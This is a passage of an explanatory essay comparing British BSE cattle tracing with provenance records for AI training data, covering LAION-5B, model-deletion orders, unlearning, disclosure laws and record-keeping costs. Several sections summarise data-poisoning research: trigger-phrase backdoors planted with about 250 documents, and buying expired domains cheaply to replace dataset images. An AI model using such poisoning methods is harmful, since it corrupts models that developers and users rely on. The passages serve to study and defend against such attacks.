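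The panel did not think the missing cattle mattered much for BSE. Other infected animals had probably come from Canada and gone through American rendering plants unnoticed, so the panel put more weight on a tighter feed ban and wider testing. Better identification would still have spared many healthy cattle and saved a lot of work. According to AVMA's *USDA*, USDA's chief vet, Ron DeHaven, pointed out that officials had weeks to search only because BSE is not contagious.

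Britain had used cattle passports for twelve years by October 2008, when Hansard's *Cattle* (2008) reported that 65,722 cattle born after 1996 were lost or untraced, equal to 0.17% of the 39.7 million animals on the database.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

A farmer can remove a cow from a herd without affecting the others, and a developer can delete a document from a training corpus in the same way. But once the developer has trained a model on that corpus, the document's influence is spread through the model's parameters, along with the influence of everything else. In that respect the model resembles a batch of meat and bone meal, from which nobody could remove the remains of one infected cow.

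The withdrawal of LAION-5B, a list of image addresses that many developers used to train image generators, shows the problem of both finding and withdrawing affected data. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 entries, about one in 1.8 million, that he suspected linked to child sexual abuse material. He started with entries that LAION's software had scored as likely to be unsafe, then compared the images' digital fingerprints with those of known illegal images. Child protection specialists and checks against outside databases confirmed 1,008 of the suspected entries.

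LAION took the dataset down at once. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from Stanford and from child protection organisations in Britain and Canada. Anyone who still had the old list could compare it with the new one and delete the entries that had been removed. This worked because every entry had an address and, in many cases, a fingerprint to match. But LAION kept no register of who had downloaded the list, so the recall depended on those people choosing to act.

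Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, was trained on part of LAION-5B, and nobody retrained it on the cleaned data. Thiel recommended that companies stop distributing models based on it unless they had added safeguards. Runway, which hosted the main copy, removed it about eight months later. By then other people had copied the model many times, and copies are still easy to find.

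Retraining might not have removed the danger either. Thiel thought the illegal images probably had some influence, but that the model could also produce such pictures by combining what it had learned separately about children and about sex. A filter for known illegal images leaves other material on both subjects in the corpus.

### Orders to delete models

American regulators have sometimes ordered companies to destroy a model because of the data used to develop it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, did this with Everalbum, a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had used customers' photographs to develop face recognition without proper consent, and had kept photographs after people closed their accounts. A 2021 settlement required the company to delete the photographs, the face data, and any model or algorithm it had developed from them "in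 whole or in part". It had 90 days, and had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

In 2022 the agency applied similar terms to WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over a weight-loss app that collected children's data. In 2023 it did the same to the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition in its shops. Rite Aid also had to tell other companies that had received the images to delete them, which amounts to an order to trace forward.

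Such an order requires the agency to know only that the photographs went into the model, not how much any one of them affected it, so batch tracking is enough. The remedy is as blunt as the slaughter of the Sunnyside calves, because a company that cannot separate the tainted part from the rest loses all of it.

These models were narrow and built by the same company that had collected the data, so there was only one step to trace and the company could train a replacement fairly cheaply. If a few thousand of a large language model's ten billion training documents were unlawful, a regulator would probably hesitate to order the model destroyed when thousands of other businesses depend on it. The sworn statement is also another paper record, and an inspector would need access to the company's computers and a way to recognise a copy to check it.

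### The Anthropic authors' settlement

In 2024 a group of authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for copying their books. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that training a model on books was fair use, which American copyright law permits, but that downloading millions of pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, which Alsup preliminarily approved that September.

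The settlement required a list of books. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate collections, chiefly Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and the titles and numbers came from those collections' catalogues. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or the equivalent Amazon number, and its owner had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration also had to come before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication. After lawyers removed duplicates and books that did not qualify, 482,460 works were left, at about $3,100 each. Authors could search the list online.

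An ISBN worked for a book roughly as an ear tag does for a cow, letting strangers match a file in a pirate collection to an owner and a registration. Web pages have no such number. The Danish food writer would have no claim for the recipes on her website, and a cookbook she had published in Denmark but never registered in the United States would not qualify either.

The settlement paid the copyright owners and required Anthropic to destroy the files it had downloaded from the two pirate collections, and copies made from them, after the final judgment and subject to any legal duty to keep evidence. Anthropic could keep the books it had bought and scanned. It did not have to destroy or retrain any model, so whatever the models had learned stayed in place. Since Alsup had already found the training lawful, the authors had little ground for demanding more.

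### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

If a model does something harmful, its developer may want to know which training documents contributed to the behavior. Records are not enough to identify them, because they show only what was in the corpus. Researchers therefore try to calculate the effect of each document, which is called training-data attribution.

The best-known method, influence functions, asks how the model's error on a particular answer would change if a document had counted slightly more in training. For a document *z* and an answer *q*, the estimated reduction in error is

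influence = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*).

Each ∇L is a list of numbers, one per parameter, showing how the model's error on that text would change if the parameter moved a little. H is a table of how the parameters interact in training. The document gets a high score if *z* and *q* push the parameters in similar directions after the correction by H. For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it heavily.

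In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. A few documents scored much higher than the rest, but influence was spread over a very large number of documents, and typical answers did not seem to come from a handful of memorised texts. In 2024 Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google searched a corpus of more than 160 billion tokens for the documents that most influenced an 8-billion-parameter model. When they traced facts, their method was best at finding passages that affected the model's predictions, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Assigning credit and changing the model's behaviour may therefore require different lists of documents.

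A high score makes a document suspect, much as sharing a herd and a birth year did for a cow. The conclusive check is to retrain the model without the document and see whether the behaviour goes away, which is practical only for small models. Tracing also has to start from something the model has produced. A developer who has seen a poisoned model produce gibberish can search for the documents behind it, but if nobody has used the trigger phrase, there is no gibberish to trace.

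### Unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, without the expense of training it again. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books from Meta's Llama 2 7B with about one hour of fine-tuning on a single graphics processor. Training the model had taken more than 184,000 processor-hours. The altered model stopped answering questions about the books, but later researchers recovered much of that knowledge.

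Other methods have had the same trouble. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities left about 21% of the targeted knowledge in place. When the researchers rounded the models' parameters to save memory, a routine step before a model goes into use, the figure rose to 83%. The methods had mostly hidden the knowledge through small adjustments to the parameters, which the rounding erased. The same year, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned "unlearned" models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then asked about others. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning.

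The results are no better for contamination. Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) poisoned image classifiers and language models, then gave several unlearning methods the poisoned examples to remove. None reliably removed the effects, even with a generous computing budget. The researchers already knew exactly which examples were bad, so a perfect record of the corpus would not have helped a developer do better.

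Distillation looks more promising. In 2025 Bruce Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to a model, partly scrambled its parameters with random noise, and trained the damaged copy to imitate the unlearned original. The copy learned the visible behaviour without most of the hidden ability. This fits other researchers' finding that subliminal traits pass between models much more weakly when the two start from different parameters. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the copy resisted attempts to restore the knowledge about as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, but the method still took 60–80% of the computing power needed for that retraining.

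### Retraining as a cull

Retraining without the unwanted documents is the only certain way to remove their influence, and it corresponds to killing the animal. Developers have two ways to avoid starting from scratch. They save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, so they could return to the last one saved before the model was trained on the bad document. They could also divide the corpus into parts called shards, train a small model on each and combine the models' answers, as Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2019. Withdrawing a document then means retraining only the model for its shard.

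Restarting from a checkpoint and retraining only the affected shards both work well for withdrawing one document and badly for many. Suppose the corpus is in random order and the model is trained on it once. The first of *k* documents to withdraw will appear on average 1/(*k* + 1) of the way through, so the developer has to redo the remaining *k*/(*k* + 1) of the training. If the corpus is split into 20 equal shards, the developer has to retrain on average 1 − 0.95ᵏ of them.

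| Documents to withdraw | Redo from last clean checkpoint | Redo affected shards, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 91% | 40% |
| 250 | 99.6% | Practically 100% |

Neither method saves much when 250 documents must be removed, the number that poisoned models of every size in experiments by Souly and colleagues. Making mince in smaller batches likewise doesn't help if every batch contains trimmings from infected animals. Splitting a language model's corpus into shards also usually makes the combined model worse.

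Arranging training data by source in advance makes it easier to withdraw. If every text from one publisher goes into one shard, the publisher's withdrawal affects only that shard, however many documents it covers. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released FlexOlmo, a design in which a data owner trains a separate module on its own material and the operator can switch that module off later. The Date-based Export Scheme similarly kept eligible cattle in separate slaughterhouses. Separating data this way suits an owner with a large archive and a contract, but not the millions of people whose pages are in a web crawl. Withdrawing data used in late fine-tuning also takes little computation, because the developer can go back to the base model and repeat only the last stage.

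### Cut-off dates for text

A developer who worries about synthetic data could use only text from before a certain date, usually the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, as some people already do. Robyn Speer, who maintained wordfreq, a widely used database of word frequencies, stopped updating it in 2024 because she thought generated text had polluted the web. Its data ends in about 2021. John Graham-Cumming, a programmer, set up a website that lists sources of text from before generated text became common. He named it after the steel that physicists salvage from old ships because it was made before nuclear fallout.

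Like the thirty-month rule, a date cutoff needs no test for the contaminant and no history of the individual document. But the date must be trustworthy, and web pages often display false ones. A site can put "2019" at the top of an article that a model wrote last week. The date a crawler saved the page is far better evidence, because text in a 2021 crawl cannot have come from a 2023 model. The certified herd scheme made the same distinction when it refused records loaded into the computer afterwards.

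A cutoff date still lets in a little machine-generated text. Researchers who examined C4, whose pages date from April 2019 or earlier, found machine-translated patents in it. A few such documents matter less than a few infected cattle, since nobody has shown that small amounts of old machine translation do lasting harm. The date also doesn't help with most of the other hazards, because old pages can contain pirated novels and people's addresses too.

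The bigger difference is that the date rule for cattle cleared animals born after the cutoff, while a date rule for text would clear documents written before it. The supply of clean cattle therefore grew with every calf. From February 1999 any British animal under thirty months old had been born after the last feed ban, and by the late 2000s almost the whole herd had. The supply of clean text can't grow, so a model trained only on it would have no information about events since 2022, and the gap would widen every year.

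Britain's arrangement from 2005 could be reversed to keep synthetic text out of a training corpus. Old text could be admitted based on its crawl date alone. Newer text would need a record of its origin, and a document without one would be treated as synthetic, just as the Welsh rules treat an animal without the right passport as born before the ban. With today's records, this would exclude most human-written web text since 2022 along with the model-written text.

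## What the records cost, and what made people keep them

British farmers had to keep cattle records because they could not sell an animal without papers, and because the government checked the records before it paid them. Without similar pressure, few AI developers would choose to train only on text with a record of its origin.

### The bill for the crisis

The crisis did less economic damage in its first year than many people had feared. *BSE crisis cost £1bn in first year* (Tasker, 1998) summarises a study that the consultants DTZ Pieda did for the government. DTZ Pieda put the net loss at between £740 million and £980 million in the twelve months after March 1996. Demand for British beef fell by 36%, but shoppers and manufacturers bought other meat instead, which offset between half and two-thirds of the potential loss. No more than 1,000 people lost their jobs, although some forecasters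 had expected 46,000 job losses.

Subsidies reduced an £806 million loss in beef sales to £81 million, so taxpayers carried most of the industry's loss. By July 1998 the government had spent about £2.5 billion on BSE schemes, and auditors expected the total to pass £3.5 billion by 2000, according to Tasker (1998), in *BSE costs set to top £3.5bn*. A minister's answer in Hansard divides a slightly lower forecast by scheme:

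| Scheme | Forecast spending, 1996–97 to 1999–2000 (£ million) |
|---|---|
| Buying and destroying cattle over thirty months old | 1,710 |
| Buying surplus beef to support the price | 770 |
| Agriculture departments' own costs | 280 |
| Disposal of carcasses and waste | 270 |
| Payments for slaughtering young calves | 210 |
| Selective cull | 180 |
| EU-funded support for the beef market | 160 |
| Other measures | 140 |
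| Savings on export refunds | −270 |
| **Total** | **3,450** |

Half of the money went on the thirty-month rule, which needed only an estimate of each animal's age. The spending breakdown doesn't list tracing separately. The total later grew. In April 2000 the agriculture minister, Nick Brown, expected it to reach £4.2 billion by spring 2002, with other EU countries paying about £487 million of that (Hansard (2000)).

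### The bill for tracing

Identifying and tracking farm animals in England cost about £55 million a year in 2003, according to the National Audit Office. The government paid about £30 million of this. Keepers paid the other £25 million, mostly for ear tags and time spent on records. England had 25 million cattle, sheep and pigs, so the cost was just over £2 an animal.

That average understates the cost of tracing cattle, because pigs and sheep moved in batches and needed far less paperwork. The Cattle Tracing System alone cost over £28 million in 2002–03, or about £2.80 a year for each of the roughly 10 million cattle it covered in Great Britain, not counting farmers' own expenses. For a £500 bullock slaughtered at two years old, that came to about 1% of its value.

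By a narrower official estimate, the system's direct running costs were between £13 million and £16 million a year from 2000 to 2004 (Hansard (2004)). This presumably leaves out farm inspections, slaughterhouse checks and capital spending. Even so, it is more than twice the £6 million a year that the government's consultant predicted in 1991, although prices had risen by roughly a third by then.

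The feed bans ended the epidemic, so tracing should be credited only with what the records changed. Comparing its £28 million cost with the full £4.2 billion would overstate its benefit by implying that it would have paid for itself 150 times over.

One such change was the end of the thirty-month rule in 2005, because the testing system that replaced it depended on birth records and cohort tracing. The rule had cost about £330 million a year in the late 1990s, or £27 million a month. If good records let ministers end it even one month earlier, the saving was about as much as the database cost in a year. The fall in BSE cases mattered more to that decision, so nobody can say how much earlier the rule ended because of the records.

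Errors accounted for much of the cost. The National Audit Office estimated that inaccurate records and paper forms cost the government at least £15 million a year in staff time, postage and EU penalties. A review in 2000 found that staff at the British Cattle Movement Service spent two-thirds of their time correcting errors. The service had expected to need about 450 people once the database covered the whole herd, but by 2003 it had around 700.

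### One employee for 40,000 cattle

Denmark did similar work with far fewer staff per animal. In 2000, British officials compared notes with other EU countries and found that Denmark had one headquarters employee for every 40,000 cattle registered in a year, while Britain had one for every 5,000. Only Portugal, with one for every 3,000, had more staff per animal than Britain.

In Denmark, a farmer-owned company runs the database. It built the system on breeding and milk records that the industry had already paid for, and in 2000 it charged farmers an annual levy of £1.40 an animal. Denmark also had no paper passports to print, post and scan back in.

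The British government thought the comparison unfair. It replied in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minute on the Twenty-seventh Report from the Committee of Public Accounts* (2004) that its inspectors had examined over two million cattle the previous year, more than Denmark's whole herd. It added that the figures were out of date and that Britain now had one employee for every 14,000 cattle.

That improvement seems to come mainly from counting different animals. The original ratio counted only the animals registered in a year, but the new one appears to count the whole herd. The Movement Service had 669 staff in July 2004, and 669 × 14,000 is about 9.4 million, close to the size of the British herd. If farmers registered about three million calves a year, which is plausible because England alone added two million cattle, there were still only about 4,500 registrations per employee.

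### Sales, subsidies and the export ban

The official records gave farmers little help in running their farms. A vet told the audit office's interviewers that dairy farmers identified cows by a number freeze-branded on the rump, because it was easier to see than an ear tag. So farmers needed some other reason to send in the forms.

Farmers' most basic reason to keep cattle records was to be able to sell the animals, and the other was to receive subsidies. English cattle and sheep farmers received just under £430 million in subsidies in 2002–03, when many earned little from farming itself. The average lowland cattle and sheep farm had made a loss in 2000 and 2001.

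From January 2000 the EU required governments to check cattle subsidy claims against their national databases. One farmer told interviewers there was no point in dodging the system "or you don't get the money". The first thorough check, of claims for 2001, found discrepancies for one animal in thirty. By December 2002 officials had reduced or rejected 15% of 285,000 claims, with planned deductions of £14 million, or about £330 for each claim affected. Farmers protested that they had posted movement cards that never arrived, or that officials had entered the details wrongly, and the final penalties came to £7 million.

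The records were worse where this pressure was missing. Sheep subsidies did not depend on the identity of each animal, and the interviewers found that farmers followed the sheep rules less closely. Farmers also had little reason to register male dairy calves, which were worth very little.

The European Commission put similar pressure on the government by penalising Britain £14 million because it could not fully check the subsidy claims for 2000. At the time, the database fully covered only cattle born since September 1998, about 40% of the herd. Britain had to spend £13 million on a census to add the older animals.

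Cattle subsidies ended in December 2004, but the single farm payment that replaced them still depended partly on following the cattle identification rules, so poor records could cost a farmer money.

The export ban also gave the British government a reason to track cattle. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 657/2006* (2006) gives two conditions for lifting it. Britain had to have fewer than 200 BSE cases per million adult cattle, and EU inspectors had to approve its controls, particularly cattle identification and testing.

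The feed bans lowered the rate enough to meet the first condition. European scientists concluded that it had fallen below 200 in the second half of 2004. The inspectors had visited in spring 2004 and found Northern Ireland's controls largely satisfactory, but not Great Britain's. They reported satisfactory progress in most areas only after a second visit in June 2005. Weak controls, which included cattle records, may therefore have kept the ban in place for several months after the disease had declined enough.

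### Sales at home and abroad

By 2002 people in the UK were eating as much beef as before the crisis. The National Audit Office credits cattle tracing with helping to protect the public from BSE, but the effect of tracing on shoppers is hard to measure. The government had also kept older cattle out of food and removed the riskiest tissues from carcasses, and shoppers could not look up an animal's record.

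Foreign buyers mostly stayed away. Before the crisis, Britain exported more than 300,000 tonnes of beef a year, worth about £650 million. In 2002, three years after exports restarted, it sent less than 10,000 tonnes abroad, some of it foreign beef. At the pre-crisis average of nearly £2,200 a tonne, those exports would have earned at most £22 million, less than the Cattle Tracing System cost that year.

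This year is an unfavorable example, because foot-and-mouth disease had stopped all exports until September 2002. The strict conditions of the Date-based Export Scheme, which included separate slaughterhouses, also deterred producers. Records reopened the export market, but the scheme's rules kept most sellers out until the full ban ended in 2006.

Trade has since grown. AHDB's *Global appetite for UK dairy and red meat sees exports hit record* (2026) puts British exports of red meat and offal at £2 billion in 2025, with 81% going to the EU. That total includes lamb and pork, so it cannot be compared directly with the £650 million figure for beef.

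### American ranchers and ear tags

The United States had a strong commercial reason to copy the European system. After one infected cow turned up in Washington State, the value of American beef exports fell from $3.2 billion in 2003 to $551 million in 2004, according to Berry and Rumley. In 2005 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) published plans for a National Animal Identification System, which would have tagged cattle electronically and tracked them from birth to death.

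The plan never became a rule. R-CALF USA's *Complaint RCALF v. USDA* (2024), a lawsuit by a ranchers' group, recounts that the agriculture secretary, Tom Vilsack, withdrew it in 2010 after widespread opposition. Ranchers objected to the cost of tags and readers, which would fall hardest on small herds. Many also didn't want the government to hold a list of their animals and land, fearing that competitors, meat packers or campaigners might get it.

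The US government also had much less leverage over ranchers than the EU had over British farmers. American beef producers received no regular per-animal payments that officials could check against a database, and they sold about nine-tenths of their beef at home. Foreign buyers asked for less than a national system. Japan, for example, reopened its market only to beef from cattle no more than 20 months old, so exporters used programmes that verified the age of those animals.

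USDA settled for a smaller rule in 2013, which required official identification for certain cattle that cross state lines. Since November 2024, new tags on these animals must be readable both electronically and by eye. The rule covers dairy cattle, animals used for rodeos and shows, and sexually intact cattle aged 18 months or more, but not most steers raised for beef. It affects about 11 million cattle a year. Northern Ag Network's *Federal Court Denies USDA Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Over EID Tag Mandate* reports that USDA has so far supplied the tags free, though the judge in the case doubted that the money would last.

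R-CALF and other groups sued to overturn the rule in October 2024. Their best argument is that USDA justified electronic tags as a way to avoid slow and mistaken readings, yet nobody has to scan them, so a farmer or vet can still read the number by eye and write it down. In September 2025 the court dismissed their claim about USDA's power to impose penalties but let the claim about scanning go ahead. In March 2026 the groups asked for a final ruling (R-CALF USA (2026)). In June the court paused the case until 31 August for settlement talks, and the rule stayed in force.

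A separate American rule for tracing food has moved slowly too. The Food and Drug Administration finalised it in 2022 for higher-risk foods such as leafy greens, soft cheeses and eggs, but it does not cover beef. Businesses will have to record set details whenever they pack, ship, receive or transform the listed foods, and be able to give the records to the agency within 24 hours. The start date was January 2026, but it moved to July 2028 after companies said they could not be ready.

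### Fines under the EU AI Act

AI developers who neglect the EU's data rules risk far larger penalties than any farmer did. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company that turns over €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

A provider can be fined for breaking its duties under the Act, including the duty to publish a training data summary. It can also be fined for ignoring a formal request for information or giving an incorrect or misleading answer. The requests that the AI Office began sending in August may reveal more than the public summaries do, because officials can ask follow-up questions and a false answer can itself lead to a fine.

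The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order the provider to withdraw it. This is the nearest equivalent to the rule that kept cattle without passports out of the market. But markets checked every animal before sale, while the Commission acts only after a model's release, one provider at a time. A company can put a model on sale without a summary of its training data, and dozens appear to have done so.

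The size of the maximum fine may therefore matter less than how often the Commission uses its powers. The subsidy checks cut an average of only a few hundred pounds from each affected claim, but they covered every claim, and farmers expected them. A provider that thinks it has a one in a hundred chance of a €600 million fine faces an expected cost of €6 million, and might reasonably decide to describe its data sources vaguely.

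A milder incentive comes from the EU's voluntary code of practice. Its copyright chapter commits providers that sign it to obey websites' instructions to crawlers and to give rights holders a contact for complaints. The Commission has said that it may take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

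Writers have little leverage of their own here. The Act gives a formal right to complain to the AI Office to companies that build on a model, but not to people whose work was used to train it.

### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, relies mainly on publicity. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it. The law covers systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022 and does not exempt small companies.

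California's law lists twelve points for the summary to cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data include copyrighted or personal material. The developer must also say whether it bought or licensed the data, when it collected them and when it first used them. It doesn't have to list websites, so the Danish food writer would learn no more from a Californian summary than from an EU one.

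The law sets no penalty of its own. Lawyers expect the state to enforce it through its unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. That amount is trivial for a large company unless a court counts each user as a separate violation.

xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It argued that the state was taking its trade secrets without compensation and forcing it to speak, and that the requirements were too vague to follow. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had described its secrets too generally to show that it was likely to win.

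### The trade-secret objection

Developers defend secrecy by arguing that rival companies buy similar chips and read the same research papers, so the choice of data accounts for much of the difference between one model and another. Working out which sources help, how to clean them and in what proportions to mix them takes many expensive failed experiments, and a competitor who could read the results would benefit without paying for them. Developers add that disclosure can't be undone, so a company that wins its case years later has still lost its secret.

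American courts take this kind of argument seriously. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made each cigarette brand's ingredients public, because it would have destroyed the manufacturers' trade secrets without compensation. The public had a much stronger interest in knowing what was in cigarettes than it has in knowing what is in most datasets.

But the Supreme Court had set a limit in 1984, in a case Monsanto brought over its pesticide data. The court agreed that trade secrets can be property. It also held that a company has no claim if it hands over data knowing that the law allows the government to disclose them, because it has accepted disclosure as a condition of selling the product. By that reasoning, a developer that releases a model in California today has a weak claim, while xAI has a better one for models it released before the state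 passed its disclosure law in September 2024.

Another objection to publishing a list of sources is that attackers can use it to find places to plant material. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that some image datasets like LAION-5B pointed to expired domains. For about $60, an attacker could have bought enough of these domains to replace 0.01% of the images in one dataset. They suggested better records as a defence. If the dataset includes a hash of each image, a developer can discard any file that has changed since the dataset was compiled.

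The strength of the trade-secret objection depends on what the developer has to disclose and to whom. A food label lists ingredients but not the method, and a data summary could likewise name the sources without giving the filters or the mix. The EU's form requires more than that, since a list of the top 10% of domains would show a rival a good deal about what the developer had collected. Secrecy about Common Crawl, though, protects almost nothing, because developers are widely known to use it and the crawl dates would not reveal their filters or mix.

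Records can also be useful without being public. EU food law requires businesses to show their supplier records to the authorities on demand, but not to publish them. Courts already treat secret training data similarly, letting the other side's lawyers search it on secure computers under a confidentiality order.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to publish filters, proportions and the terms of private deals, but a poor reason to avoid keeping records or showing them to a regulator.

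### The price of records for 10 trillion tokens

Developers could also object that record-keeping costs too much. A rough estimate for a corpus of 10 trillion tokens shows that the cost depends almost entirely on how much of the work people have to do.

The estimate assumes 10 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, from 50 million website domains. Each document's record takes 500 bytes, enough for a web address, a date, a hash, the website's instructions to crawlers, and codes for filters and licences. The text takes four bytes per token. Cloud storage costs 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month, and the developer keeps three copies of everything. An engineer costs $400,000 a year, and a person checking permissions costs $20 an hour.

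| Task | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Store a record of every document | 5 terabytes × 3 copies | About $4,000 a year |
| Store the full text as well | 40 terabytes × 3 copies | About $33,000 a year |
| Build and run the software | 10 engineers | $4 million a year |
| Check the terms of the largest tenth of domains by hand | 5 million × 10 minutes | $17 million |
| Check every domain by hand | 50 million × 10 minutes | $167 million |
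| Check every document by hand | 10 billion × 2 minutes | $6.7 billion |

The storage figures could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion. The labour figures matter much more, and they are guesses. A project that needed 30 engineers would cost $12 million a year, and a thorough check of who owns a website might take an hour.

Automatic records would cost about $4 million a year, or 0.04 cents per document. If keeping records on a document cost as much as it does for a British cow, £2.80 a year, the bill would be £28 billion a year. Documents cost less because a crawler can record the address and time of every page as it saves it, whereas a farmer has to catch each calf. For comparison, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train.

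Checking permission is the expensive part, because somebody has to read terms and contracts. Checking by source cuts the cost from billions to millions, and AI could cut it further. If a model read 5,000 tokens of terms for each domain at $1 per million tokens, covering all 50 million domains would cost $250,000. The model would make mistakes, and a 5% error rate would mislabel 2.5 million domains. The terms also would not show whether a site had the right to publish its content.

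These prices apply only to records that a developer makes as it collects the data. Adding records later costs more and works less well. Britain's census of older cattle, for example, left many animals without a recorded date of birth. A developer that had deleted the web addresses of its pages could search old crawls for matching text, but many pages would match several addresses or none.

Bookkeeping is cheap for a large developer. It would be harder for a small one, which would need nearly as much software for a corpus a hundredth of the size. American ranchers with small herds complained of the same problem with tag readers.

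### Deleted books and lost file names

The larger cost to a developer is potential legal liability, because recording that it used a pirated book creates evidence against it. American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work a company wilfully infringes, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors relied on the catalogues of the pirate collections the company had downloaded.

OpenAI's book datasets show how much a missing record can matter. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed two collections, "Books1" and "Books2", with 12 billion and 55 billion tokens, and said only that they came from the internet. OpenAI deleted both in 2022, before any author had sued. When authors sued, it said it had deleted the collections because it had stopped using them. It later argued that its reasons were confidential because they involved communications with its lawyers. In November 2025 Magistrate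 Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages about the deletion. The authors wanted the messages because they could show that OpenAI deleted the books for fear of a lawsuit, and so had reason to think it was infringing.

In their lawsuit against OpenAI, lawyers for *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* searched the company's training data on computers it had set up for them. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of their search results. The engineers recovered most of the files but not the original file names and folders, so the lawyers could not use them to show where the newspapers' articles had gone into OpenAI's models. OpenAI blamed a change to the computers that the newspapers had requested. Either way, the newspapers had to redo much of the work, after more than 150 hours of searching.

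A missing record hurts different people in cattle tracing and in AI training. A farmer could not sell an animal without its passport, so he had a strong reason to find a missing one. In a copyright case, the author generally has to prove that the company copied the work, so a missing record hurts the author most. Courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence, but usually only if it already expected a lawsuit.

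The proposed TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in the US Senate in 2025, would let a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer used their work demand the relevant training records. If the developer did not produce them, the court would presume that the developer had copied the work unless the developer could show otherwise. The Welsh rules on older cattle likewise settle doubtful cases against the farmer.

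The presumption would settle only whether the company had copied the work. A developer could still argue that training on it was fair use, as the judge in the Anthropic case accepted. That defence is much weaker for a book from a pirate library, so developers have the most reason to lose the records of those books.
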